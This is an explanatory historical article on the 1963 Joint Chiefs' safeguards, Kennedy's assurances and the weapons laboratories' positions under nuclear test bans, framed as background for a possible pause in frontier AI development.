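# Safeguards and funding guarantees for weapons laboratories under nuclear test bans, and whether an AI pause could use them

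## What did the nuclear test bans stop, and why did weapons laboratories object?

Safeguards, in the history of nuclear test bans, are measures that the United States promised to take on its own, within the terms of a ban, to offset the military risks of joining it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services who advise the president, first asked for them in 1963, when the government agreed to confine its nuclear tests to underground sites. Much of what they asked for concerned the laboratories that design the weapons: money, staff, work to do, and the means to start testing again. President Bill Clinton offered a similar set in the 1990s, when he sought to end testing altogether. (The word also names the international inspection of civilian nuclear plants, which is a separate matter.)

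A pause in developing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems would raise a similar problem. Researchers and companies would have to give up work they value, and a government might try to win their acceptance by compensating them.

### The laboratories and their owners

Three laboratories design American nuclear warheads: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. Sandia began as a wartime branch of Los Alamos for designing, testing and assembling ordnance, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Weapons Complex*.

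The federal government owns all three laboratories, but contractors run them and employ the staff. In *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts about 59,000 contractor employees at eight sites: the three laboratories, four production sites, and the Nevada site where most American tests took place. Dylan Spaulding notes in a presentation on the weapons complex that groups of contractors have run the laboratories since 2005, and that this change altered their costs and incentives.

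The agency responsible for the US nuclear weapons programme has changed several times, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024) by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress. The Atomic Energy Commission oversaw the programme from 1946 to 1974, and a short-lived successor handed it to the Department of Energy in 1977. Since 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within that department, has run it. Congress authorises and appropriates the money every year. For fiscal year 2025, the president requested $19.9 billion for NNSA's weapons work. Any promise to keep the laboratories strong therefore depends on future budgets, which a president can propose but only Congress can pass.

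The armed services were the weapons laboratories' customer, and could sometimes accept a limit on testing that the laboratories disliked. The Defense Department buys and operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines and states what it needs from the warheads, while the Energy Department designs and produces the warheads. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* laid out the case made by supporters of a test ban in the mid-1980s, including their complaint that the military could treat warheads as "a free good", separately funded and ordered to specification.

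### What a test tells a designer

A nuclear explosive test detonates a nuclear weapon under controlled conditions to check that it works and measure what it does. The United States counts 1,054 tests of its own between 1945 and 1992, 928 of them in Nevada, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

Designers wanted tests mainly to find out whether a new design worked. A warhead has to fit its missile in weight, volume and centre of gravity, and has to survive violent acceleration, so a new missile often needed a new warhead. Opponents of a complete ban told the National Academies that existing warheads would make future missiles less effective, and in some cases would not fit at all. Supporters agreed that a ban would hold back new weapons, and wanted one for that reason.

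Tests also showed what an explosion does to other equipment. In a 1962 test called Starfish, the United States set off a device of about one megaton (a million tons of TNT) at an altitude of 400 kilometres. It unexpectedly damaged satellites at great distances. Other experiments exposed circuits, sensors and guidance systems to radiation to see whether they would still work in a nuclear war. Supporters of a ban answered that X-ray generators, particle accelerators and ordinary explosives could supply enough of this information.

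By the late 1970s the argument had moved to ageing. Parts corrode and materials decay, and a fault common to one type of warhead could disable a large share of the missiles that carry it. The National Academies describe two cases that the laboratories' side often cited:

- The Polaris A1, a submarine missile warhead, contained a mechanical device to prevent a small nuclear explosion if fire or shock set off its chemical explosive. After some years the device began to jam, and a jammed warhead would have given only a fraction of its intended yield. Repairs failed, and the government replaced the warhead with a new design, which required testing.
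- In some thermonuclear weapons the primary, the first stage that sets off the rest, contained tritium, a form of hydrogen that loses half its quantity every 12 years. A test revealed that the decay had weakened the primary more than designers had calculated, so that the device failed to operate correctly. Further tests established how long such weapons would keep.

Supporters replied that neither case had strictly needed a nuclear test. Better production standards and regular replacement would have dealt with the Polaris device's fault, and fresh tritium would have dealt with the decay. The reply is more convincing for Polaris, because engineers had already found the fault and used testing to approve a different design. In the tritium case, a test revealed the size of the problem. The laboratories knew that tritium decays and could have replaced it early as a precaution, but they would have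 been guarding against an error they had not yet discovered.

The longer-term dispute was over whether the country could keep rebuilding old warheads exactly. Laboratory and military opponents of a ban expected small changes in materials and manufacturing to accumulate until nobody could be sure the warheads would work. Supporters thought that careful planning and stocks of the original materials would prevent this. Some supporters conceded that leaders might lose a little confidence in the weapons after a generation without tests. They welcomed this because some doubt would discourage a surprise attack on an enemy's missiles, which requires near-certainty that one's own will work, but would still leave the threat of retaliation credible.

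### What each limit forbids

American testing has come under four main limits, and they differ in legal force as well as in scope.

| Limit | What it forbids | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country | In force since October 1963; the United States is a party |
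| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons (150,000 tons of TNT) | The Senate consented in 1990; the United States is a party |
| US moratorium, since 1992 | All American nuclear explosive tests | Began as an act of Congress; continues as presidential policy |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), 1996 | All nuclear explosions | The United States signed in 1996; the Senate rejected it in 1999; not in force |

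The 1963 treaty ended explosions like Starfish, which were the best means of studying high-altitude effects, but it still allowed underground tests for weapon design. The 1974 treaty, between only the United States and the Soviet Union, limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The limit mattered to the laboratories, which wanted to test as close to it as they could, though some advocates of a complete ban thought it so high as to be meaningless. The two governments agreed not to treat one or two slight, accidental breaches a year as violations. The Senate did not approve the treaty for sixteen years, but both governments said they would observe the limit in the meantime. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to individual explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals.

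By its own terms, the 1992 act no longer prohibits American underground nuclear tests. It banned them after September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since then. The moratorium now depends on presidents' decisions, and successive presidents have kept it.

The CTBT would go further than any earlier treaty. Under the standard the United States applies to it, a test may not produce any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. This allows subcritical experiments, in which scientists compress plutonium with chemical explosives without starting such a reaction. By May 2024, the United States had conducted 34 of these since the moratorium began. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. It has 179 parties, according to the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal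 to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but nine of the 44 are not among them. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

Countries have tested less than the treaty's status would suggest. The last Soviet test was in 1990, the last Chinese test was in 1996 and the last test by any country was North Korea's in 2017, according to *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?* from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security. In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Christopher Wright, said this meant experiments without a nuclear explosion. The White House had not confirmed that interpretation when the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy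 group, reported it. The Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, interprets later events as showing that the government intends to match what it believes Russia and China are doing, but calls the outlook for American testing unclear. In July 2026 GAO still described the United States as observing the moratorium. On 30 September NNSA (2026) announced an underground blast, intended to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, that used only chemical explosives.

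### Influence without a vote

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 take part, so 34 can block it. The Senate approved the 1963 treaty by 80 to 19 and the 1974 treaty by 98 to 0. It rejected the CTBT by 48 to 51, with one senator voting "present", so the treaty lacked even a simple majority.

The Joint Chiefs and the laboratory directors have no vote on a treaty and no legal veto, but their testimony can influence senators. Few senators can judge for themselves whether a warhead will still work in twenty years, and an uneasy witness gives a doubtful senator a respectable reason to vote no. Presidents know this and adjust their plans before any vote. In early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept three inspections of its territory a year, and the United States wanted seven. Some participants saw five as the obvious compromise, but according to the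 National Academies, President John F. Kennedy worried about opposition from the military, the laboratories and influential members of Congress, and did not propose it. Under President Jimmy Carter, the laboratories strongly opposed a complete test ban, and senior officers had doubts about it. Carter needed those officers to support SALT II, a separate treaty on long-range weapons, and his administration put off the hard decisions on testing.

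A determined president could still overrule opponents of a test ban. Dwight Eisenhower did so in 1958, when he followed the advice of his new science advisory committee and opened the way to test ban talks over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. A moratorium, unlike a treaty, also doesn't require two-thirds of the Senate. Congress imposed the 1992 moratorium through an amendment to a spending bill, which needs only ordinary majorities and the president's signature.

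### The objections, and safeguards as an answer

The case against test limits, which the laboratories shared with many in the military, rested on three feared losses.

One objection, which laboratory representatives stressed at the 1963 hearings, was that they would learn much less if they had to test underground. The laboratories had broader objections to a complete ban, because it would stop new designs and experiments on weapons effects, as well as the final check on an ageing warhead.

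The laboratories also worried about losing staff. Specialists may leave if they have nothing challenging to do, and written records do not preserve everything they know. This worry continued after the Cold War. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, quotes Defense Secretary Robert Gates on "a serious brain drain" among veteran designers and technicians. A lack of money may not have been the only problem, since the report also records an argument that the laboratories could have eased their staff shortages by moving a small part of their funds from new buildings to hiring.

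Opponents' remaining fear was that the country would be unable to restart testing if a rival broke the ban, and they could point to experience. American, British and Soviet testing stopped in late 1958. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, began the next day, and conducted 30 atmospheric tests within 60 days. The United States carried out small underground tests within two weeks but was not fully prepared for a large atmospheric series until the following spring. The delay would be longer now. *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, casts doubt on whether underground testing could resume even within a few months, and the official goal is to resume 24 to 36 months after a president's decision. Yet a 2012 National Academies study, which the Congressional Research Service cites,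 attributed the wait more to environmental, health and safety rules than to lost equipment or technical requirements. A president could waive those rules in a national emergency.

Safeguards addressed these fears without changing the treaty. The Congressional Research Service defines them as unilateral measures, consistent with a treaty, that strengthen American nuclear weapons and intelligence. The four safeguards of 1963 provided for continued underground testing, strong laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of other countries. Clinton could not offer underground testing when he sought a complete ban, so stockpile stewardship, a programme for maintaining warheads without nuclear tests, took its place.

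The Congressional Research Service also explains that such safeguards appeal to politicians because they are something to bargain with, and bargaining often changes votes, whereas debate over a treaty's merits seldom does. Safeguards are less likely to persuade a senator who believes that nothing can replace a test. They can also lose the treaty support among those who want a test ban as a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons and see little sense in paying to maintain the weapons programme.

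Whether safeguards "worked" depends on whose consent they were meant to win. The Joint Chiefs wanted forces they could rely on and protection against Soviet gains. The laboratories wanted to protect their experiments and staff. Senators had to decide whether a treaty would make the country safer, and they also had to answer to voters. In 1963 the chiefs supported the Limited Test Ban Treaty once the administration had formally accepted their four conditions. Witnesses from the laboratories kept stressing its technical drawbacks, but the Senate approved it. In 1999 the chiefs again supported ratification with a package of safeguards, this time for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, but the Senate voted it down.

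## What did the Joint Chiefs ask for in 1963, and why?

The Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up their four safeguards less than two years after the Soviet Union abruptly ended the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961. During the moratorium, the US government told its testers to stay ready but gradually stopped paying for readiness. Several of the Chiefs' requests in 1963 addressed losses the country suffered in those three years.

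### A halt without guarantees

On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States was ready to open test ban talks on 31 October and to suspend its tests for a year during the talks. The Soviet Union kept testing until 3 November, then stopped too. No treaty bound either government. Eisenhower later extended the halt to the end of 1959. He declared the United States free to resume testing after that, but promised to give notice first. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, answered that his country would not test unless the West did. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

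*An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) describes what the moratorium did to the people and places that carried out American tests. William Ogle led the test division at Los Alamos and served as scientific deputy to the commanders of the Pacific tests. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) commissioned his history for officials who might have to resume testing quickly, and four colleagues completed it after he died in 1984. Ogle had an interest in claiming that a halt does damage, but he also reported evidence that weakens that claim.

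Eisenhower had seen the danger, and in August 1958 he told the AEC and the Defense Department to keep their ability to test. But he also wanted a smaller federal budget, and the AEC cut its operating funds for weapons by about $10 million for fiscal year 1960. By the spring of 1959 senior officials thought any future tests would take place underground or in deep space, because they expected public fear of radioactive fallout to force at least a ban on atmospheric tests. They therefore let the ability to test in the atmosphere lapse.

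The main site for such tests was Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll that the United States held as a United Nations trust territory. Ogle's figures show how quickly the organisation behind it shrank:

- The Army, which ran the base, had about 1,000 people there at the end of 1958, fewer than 400 by the end of July 1959 and 20 that December. A contractor took over the upkeep, so the atoll did not empty as fast as those numbers suggest. By early 1960 the AEC planned to cut the contractor's staff from 450 to 300, and the yearly cost from $8.6 million to about $5 million.
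- The scientific task group that had organised overseas tests for more than ten years ceased to exist on 31 August 1959. Its planning staff of about 60 had collected each experimenter's requirements and arranged the buildings and transport. Ogle thought its loss possibly the most serious single step in the decline of atmospheric testing.
- The Air Force Special Weapons Center, one of the Defense Department's own laboratories, went from roughly 1,000 people in 1958 to 14 in 1961.

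In late 1959 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates ordered all preparations for weapons tests to stop from the start of 1960. In July 1960 the AEC handed Eniwetok to the Pacific Missile Range, and the Air Force had already begun using it as a target for missile exercises. Ogle called the atoll "an almost useless piece of real estate".

The Joint Chiefs took part in the rundown when they recommended, in June 1960, reducing the task force for Pacific tests to a planning group of ten people. Eight months later they urged the new president, Kennedy, to resume atmospheric tests if 60 days of negotiation produced no agreement.

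### How the laboratories kept going

The weapons laboratories fared better during the moratorium than the military test organisation because they found other work. Ogle thought they needed money and a task that would give their staff "a sense of mission". Livermore promoted Plowshare, a programme of nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging harbours. It also took on much of the research into detecting underground tests and was developing a nuclear-powered ramjet engine. Los Alamos put its test division in charge of trials of reactors for nuclear rockets, which kept engineers and radiochemists in practice.

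Specialists whose skills applied only to weapons tests did worse. Los Alamos split up the group that measured how a chain reaction develops inside a bomb, and for some time it risked losing the ability to make those measurements. Another group, which took detailed measurements of the inner workings of thermonuclear devices, had very poor morale by the end. Still, Ogle concluded that by late 1960 the laboratories had preserved their ability to test and had more people working in some important fields than before. His account gives more support to the idea that related work can hold a laboratory together than to the fear that a halt in testing will empty one within three years.

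Constant readiness was also hard on the staff. In March 1960 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, argued that testing was so unlikely that year that his laboratory should concentrate on long-term work and keep test preparations "very much on the back burner". He expected this to cause little delay if the order to test ever came, and to spare his staff the strain of repeatedly preparing for tests that did not happen.

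### The Soviet tests of 1961 and the American delay

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and the French tests were among its complaints. Counts of the Soviet tests that followed vary. John Foster, a former director of Livermore who wrote the foreword to Ogle's book, gives a figure of 45 shots in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton, and saw every sign of careful preparation. Kennedy said of the Soviet Union that "if they fool us twice, it is our fault".

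The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962, partly because of how it had spent money during the moratorium. The AEC had kept crews digging tunnels in Nevada, at first for possible weapons tests and later for research on detecting explosions. In the Pacific, the government had to rebuild its task force and get access to a new base, Christmas Island, which was then under British control. The delay was also political, because Kennedy had promised in his 1960 campaign that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests, and in August 1961 he was preparing only for underground ones.

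Ogle believed that the United States would have used Eniwetok in 1961 and 1962 if it had kept the site in working order. But he was not sure that testers would have learned more there or started sooner. Letting the site run down made the return to testing more painful and expensive, but it may not explain the delay.

How much the delay mattered is also uncertain. In early August 1961 a panel of scientists led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told Kennedy there was no urgent technical need to resume testing. Bradbury, a member, opposed the United States breaking the moratorium first, but warned that the Soviet Union could overtake the United States if it tested in the atmosphere while Americans tested only underground. The Limited Test Ban Treaty would remove that danger as long as both sides obeyed it, but a sudden Soviet withdrawal would bring the danger back.

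### From doubt to conditional support

Before the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for safeguards, they told the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, that a ban on all but underground tests would be "militarily disadvantageous" and that only overriding non-military considerations could justify it. They gave this view in their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963).

The Joint Chiefs had judged the proposed treaty against six criteria. Some concerned the Soviet Union and the treaty's terms, such as whether the United States could leave easily. Two others were that the United States would test underground fast enough to keep making progress and would stay ready to test in the atmosphere. The Chiefs doubted that the treaty would satisfy their criteria on Soviet advantage and Soviet cheating. They thought, for example, that the Soviet Union could carry out occasional tests of up to 20 kilotons,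 at altitudes of 10 to 50 kilometres, over remote parts of the southern hemisphere without being caught.

Less than four weeks later they supported ratification. By then negotiators in Moscow had finished the text, and the Chiefs said that they had set aside their earlier positions in order to judge it afresh. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* contains four criteria for the treaty:

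- The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, a significant lead in an important area of weapons technology that the United States could not overcome under the treaty.
- Successful Soviet cheating must not seriously upset the balance of military power.
- The United States must be able to withdraw without undue delay if it had reasonable evidence of a violation or if its national interests were in danger.
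- If the treaty did not fully satisfy the criteria on Soviet advantage and cheating, it must bring adequate advantages elsewhere.

The treaty did fall short in preventing a Soviet advantage. The Chiefs believed that the Soviet Union led in very powerful weapons and in knowledge of their effects, and that the United States could not catch up without atmospheric tests. The Soviet Union could probably use underground tests to erase any American lead in small battlefield weapons. But the Chiefs had never attached much importance to the largest bombs. They also pointed out that technology was only one part of military strength. They considered the United States clearly ahead in its ability to fight a strategic nuclear war when the number of weapons and the means of delivering them were counted.

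The Chiefs had become much less worried about Soviet cheating. They thought secret tests in outer space would be difficult and expensive, and other secret tests would run a fairly high risk of detection. They wrote that any resulting Soviet progress would be "a relatively minor factor", provided that the United States maintained adequate safeguards. They also accepted the treaty's withdrawal clause, which required 90 days' notice.

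The Chiefs decided in favor of the treaty because of its political advantages. They hoped it would deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China and discourage other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. They described these advantages as compensating for the technical disadvantages, but the benefit would go to the country as a whole, not specifically to the laboratories or others whose experiments the treaty would stop.

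In August the Chiefs still wanted underground testing and readiness to resume atmospheric tests, but they no longer treated either as a criterion for the treaty. No agreement with Moscow could guarantee that Congress would pay for tests in Nevada or an airfield in the Pacific. Dropping these criteria made the Chiefs' support easier to obtain, because the administration could meet their demands without reopening negotiations.

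It is harder to say how much of the change came from persuasion. During their review, the Chiefs consulted the State Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the AEC, including its laboratories. Neither the July memorandum nor the August statement records what any of them contributed, so it is unclear from these documents whether the laboratories asked for the pledge about laboratories.

### The four safeguards and the fears behind them

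In **Safeguard A**, the Chiefs asked for "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground test programmes that would improve American weapons in every area of military importance. They feared that the Soviet Union, which could also test underground, would catch up if American weapons stopped improving. The Congressional Research Service sees both this safeguard and the one on atmospheric readiness as reflecting uncertainty about how much designers could learn from underground tests. Frequent underground tests would partly make up for the loss of atmospheric testing, and readiness to resume atmospheric tests would be a fallback if they proved inadequate.

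In July the Joint Chiefs of Staff had observed that underground tests, if frequent enough, could also keep the laboratories active and help them retain key scientists. The Chiefs' most valuable request for the laboratories may therefore have been permission to continue much of their normal work, rather than money to replace it.

Under Safeguard B, the Chiefs wanted the government to maintain modern laboratory facilities and programmes in "theoretical and exploratory nuclear technology" to attract scientists, retain them and keep them working on nuclear weapons. During the moratorium, Los Alamos kept its engineers busy, but its specialists in weapons measurements lost their purpose. This suggests that the danger of losing staff was real but uneven. A general promise to support the laboratories might not protect the small groups whose skills were hardest to replace.

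**Safeguard C** required the United States to keep the facilities and resources needed to resume atmospheric tests promptly if its security required them or the Soviet Union broke the treaty. The Chiefs accepted the withdrawal clause, but they worried that the Soviet Union might abruptly abandon the treaty and begin a comprehensive series of atmospheric tests. The Soviet Union had done much the same in 1961, though the Chiefs did not mention it at this point.

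**Safeguard D (monitoring)** called for the United States to improve its ability to check compliance, detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity. Following nuclear activity in general mattered as well as catching cheating, because the surprise of 1961 had come from hidden preparations, which instruments that detect explosions could not have revealed in advance. The Chiefs qualified only this safeguard, asking for improvement "within feasible and practical limits".

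The Chiefs' most serious reservation was their fear that "a euphoria in the West" would gradually weaken vigilance and the willingness to keep spending on defence, both in the United States and among its allies. None of the four safeguards dealt with this directly, but together they were meant to show that the United States still intended to maintain and improve its forces. The Chiefs wanted that evidence to accompany ratification.

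What happened at Eniwetok partly supports this fear. The government dismantled most of its Pacific test organisation within two years, although no agreement required it to. But officials did so because they wanted to save money and had guessed wrongly about which tests they would need. Euphoria does little to explain the decision, since many of them were deeply suspicious of the Soviet Union at the time. A government could therefore let its readiness decline again even if nobody relaxed about the Soviet threat.

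### What Kennedy promised

Only the administration could commit itself to the safeguards the Chiefs asked for. On 9 September 1963, the Senate's majority and minority leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, visited Kennedy and suggested that he clarify his policy in writing. The next day, two weeks before the Senate approved the treaty, Kennedy's *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963) gave them eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". Four of them correspond to the Chiefs' safeguards.

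| Safeguard | Joint Chiefs of Staff, 12 August | Kennedy, 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| A. Underground testing | "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programmes to improve weapons in all important areas | Testing "vigorously and diligently carried forward", with the necessary equipment, facilities, staff and funds |
| B. Laboratories | "modern nuclear laboratory facilities and programs" that will attract and retain scientists | "strong weapons laboratories in a vigorous program of weapons development" |
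| C. Readiness | Facilities and resources to begin atmospheric tests "promptly" | "a posture of readiness to resume testing" in the forbidden environments |
| D. Monitoring | Better ability to monitor the treaty, detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity | Detection facilities "expanded and improved as required" |

The laboratory pledge changed most. The Chiefs had said that scientists would need modern facilities and exploratory research in order to stay. Kennedy promised strong laboratories that would develop weapons, but did not mention recruiting or keeping staff. His wording was more reassuring to a senator who worried about new Soviet weapons, but a laboratory director would have found it harder to use in an argument about salaries or basic research.

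On readiness, the Chiefs had asked for physical things that an inspector could count, and they had wanted tests to begin promptly. A "posture" is much harder to measure. Kennedy said that the United States could resume atmospheric testing "forthwith" if the Soviet Union violated the treaty, but he was asserting a legal right. The country had also had that right in September 1961, when it lacked the means to use it.

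Kennedy's promise on monitoring was also narrower, because it covered treaty violations but not the wider monitoring of Soviet and Chinese nuclear work. His promise on underground testing was firmer than the Chiefs' text in one respect, since it explicitly included funds. He also said underground tests would continue until other nations changed their policies enough to make a more comprehensive treaty possible, a prospect the Chiefs had not mentioned.

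In his other four assurances, Kennedy confirmed that the treaty did not limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons in war, that the United States would respond if anyone used Cuba to get around the treaty, and that signing alongside East Germany did not mean recognising its government. He also promised to continue developing nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes. That promise protected a programme that Livermore had promoted for years and relied on during the moratorium, though Kennedy did not present it as a benefit to the laboratories.

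Neither the Chiefs nor Kennedy named a sum of money or an end date. This let the government adjust its spending as circumstances changed, but a later president could also spend much less and still claim to maintain strong laboratories.

### Taylor's tests of whether the promises were being kept

On 14 August, a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee had already asked for details of how the administration would carry out the safeguards. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied on 23 August with criteria for judging whether the administration's plans were adequate. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), the record of a congressional hearing that October, reprints his letter.

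Taylor was most demanding about underground tests. He wanted the tests to serve as many as feasible of the aims the country would have had without a treaty, at a pace that made full use of the existing laboratories. If the laboratories were too small for the work, he wanted the government to expand them. He also opposed restricting the type or size of tests more than the spirit of the treaty required.

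Taylor asked for the laboratories to have "adequate" budgets, modern facilities, "positive personnel policies", and research broad and forward-looking enough to attract able people. He did not specify a minimum budget or number of staff, or a rate of departures that would count as a failure. For monitoring, he wanted vigorous research and improvements in detection that were "both feasible and remunerative", which also left much to the judgement of whoever had to pay.

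Only readiness came with numbers. As an immediate objective, the United States should be able to carry out atmospheric tests within these times:

- about two months for proof tests, which check weapons already in the stockpile
- two to three months for tests of complete weapon systems
- about three months for tests of new designs
- about six months for experiments on the effects of nuclear explosions

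All of these were shorter than the interval between the Soviet resumption in September 1961 and the first American atmospheric series, and much shorter than the year's notice planners had allowed for Eniwetok by the end of 1959. Taylor also wanted all the agencies to share one plan, with regular updates and checks, but he allowed cost to influence the reaction times. McNamara had told senators that the six-month target for effects tests was the hardest to maintain and would take about a year to reach.

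Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, adopted these criteria almost word for word in a letter of the same date, which is also in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy record. He generally changed Taylor's "should" to "will". He also described practical steps, several of which would restore what the country had lost during the moratorium. The government was enlarging the base at Johnston Island in the Pacific, preparing aircraft to drop and measure test devices, and maintaining the core of a joint task force. The laboratories would develop designs for possible atmospheric tests far enough that they could build a device in about the time needed to prepare the test.

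Gilpatric wrote that the AEC and the Defense Department had committed about $55 million to Johnston Island for fiscal years 1963 and 1964. The money covered work already under way, and he set no level of spending for later years. He added that the administration would request funds if the laboratories needed more facilities for underground testing.

The laboratories were already working on reactors, controlled fusion, peaceful explosives, nuclear rockets and the nuclear ramjet, and staff could take sabbaticals or study at affiliated universities. Gilpatric expected all this, together with weapons work, to be "more than sufficient" to attract and retain first-rate people. Much of the same work had sustained the laboratories between 1958 and 1961, when they could not test at all, and now they would also have underground tests.

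The Joint Chiefs told the subcommittee that Gilpatric's plans met the requirements they then foresaw. Taylor conceded that the criteria were "necessarily general" and that specific standards would require more study. The cost was uncertain. At the October hearing, Representative Craig Hosmer of California estimated that the safeguards would need about $1 billion in facilities and equipment, plus $250 million a year to keep them ready. He assumed the Joint Committee would oversee the work for Congress. Within the administration, the AEC and the Defense Department shared responsibility, and Hosmer said he did not know whether anyone was in overall charge.

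## Did the safeguards win the 1963 treaty its support?

The safeguards helped win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who made them a condition of supporting the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The safeguards do not appear to have changed the mind of any leading figure at the weapons laboratories. They reassured hesitant senators, but the treaty passed with 14 votes to spare and might have passed without the safeguards.

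### The laboratories

Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, testified to the Senate for the treaty, but John Foster, the director of Livermore, testified against it. Edward Teller, a former director of Livermore, and Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, also testified against it. *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, reports these positions. The Federation had itself sent two witnesses to support the treaty.

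Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and led the debate for the treaty, told the Senate that every witness except Teller believed the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and that the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks (Congressional Record, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1963). His claim is hard to reconcile with the opposition of Foster and Strauss, and he had an obvious interest in making Teller look isolated.

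Teller told the senators that signing the treaty had been a mistake and that ratifying it would be "an enormously greater mistake", as Time's *Defense* reported. His main concern was defence against ballistic missiles. He believed that Khrushchev's scientists had learned how to protect their country from the Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962, and that the treaty would stop Americans from learning the same. He admitted that a workable American system would probably cost $50 billion.

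Teller also said the Soviet Union might exploit the treaty. It could build an anti-missile system without fully proving it, leave the treaty in a day, and set off 100 or 500 explosions in the following week. He said the United States would be lucky to start meaningful tests within three months. General Taylor wanted the country to be able to test new designs in about the same time, so even if the government fully kept its promise of readiness, the delay Teller feared would have remained.

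Other scientists disputed Teller's premises. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research and another former director of Livermore, told the Senate that most of the difficulties in missile defence had little to do with nuclear testing. A defender had to spot incoming missiles early, tell warheads from decoys, track many objects at once and hit them. Designers could develop the defensive warheads through underground tests. Several technical witnesses said that Teller had spent his career on bombs, not missile defence systems.

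Opponents also wanted atmospheric tests to develop very powerful bombs, to check whether missile sites would survive an attack, and to find out whether American warheads could get through Soviet defences. FAS names Bradbury among the witnesses who answered them. These witnesses pointed out that the United States could have developed very large bombs during the 1950s and had repeatedly chosen not to. They said it could allow for doubts about missile sites by building them conservatively, spreading them out and having plenty of them. Their answer on warheads was less complete, because underground tests could show how a warhead stood up to radiation but not fully how it stood up to blast.

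Some technical witnesses thought the ban did not by itself require a great increase in the activities the safeguards covered. George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, was asked whether the country could safely wait out the treaty's 90 days' notice before testing again. He replied that a typical weapon system took three to eight years to develop. Witnesses who considered the safeguards partly unnecessary probably did not support the treaty because of them.

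The disagreement between the laboratories was also older than the safeguards. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr and Montford, 2003), Teller was arguing in August 1958 that a country could muffle the shock waves from an underground test, while Carson Mark of Los Alamos disagreed. Bradbury had opposed being the first to break the moratorium in 1961, so supporting a treaty two years later was not a big change for him.

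The safeguards may have made the treaty easier for Livermore to accept, but they did not win its leaders' endorsement. Teller's record shows this most clearly. In September 1958 he wanted any partial ban to allow underground tests that were small or impossible to detect. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests of any size, and the administration was promising to carry them out vigorously, but he still opposed the treaty. Foster also opposed it, although he ran a laboratory that stood to benefit from the promised money and work.

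### The Joint Chiefs

The Chiefs changed their position. In April 1963 they had argued that the United States could achieve or maintain superiority only through "an energetic test program in all environments". Burr and Montford judge that the Chiefs' testimony against a treaty would have doomed it, and that the administration neutralised their opposition by accepting their conditions on testing and monitoring.

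In their August statement, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave more weight to the treaty's political gains, such as a deeper split between the Soviet Union and China, than to the safeguards. They presented the safeguards as a way to reduce the treaty's risks, and concluded that the country could accept those risks "if adequate safeguards are established".

Some evidence suggests that their interest in the politics was genuine. On 27 July, two days after negotiators initialled the treaty, Taylor wrote to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, asking for help preparing for the hearings. He enclosed political questions that the Chiefs wanted answered, according to *July 1963*, a State Department list of documents from that month. Rusk later told senators that the treaty had already brought on China's sharpest attack yet on the Soviet Union. In the Congressional Record (1963) for 19 September, he calls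 this a significant sacrifice for Moscow to have made. But a political argument was also convenient for the Chiefs, because it let them support a treaty that they had called militarily disadvantageous in July without saying that their military judgement had been wrong.

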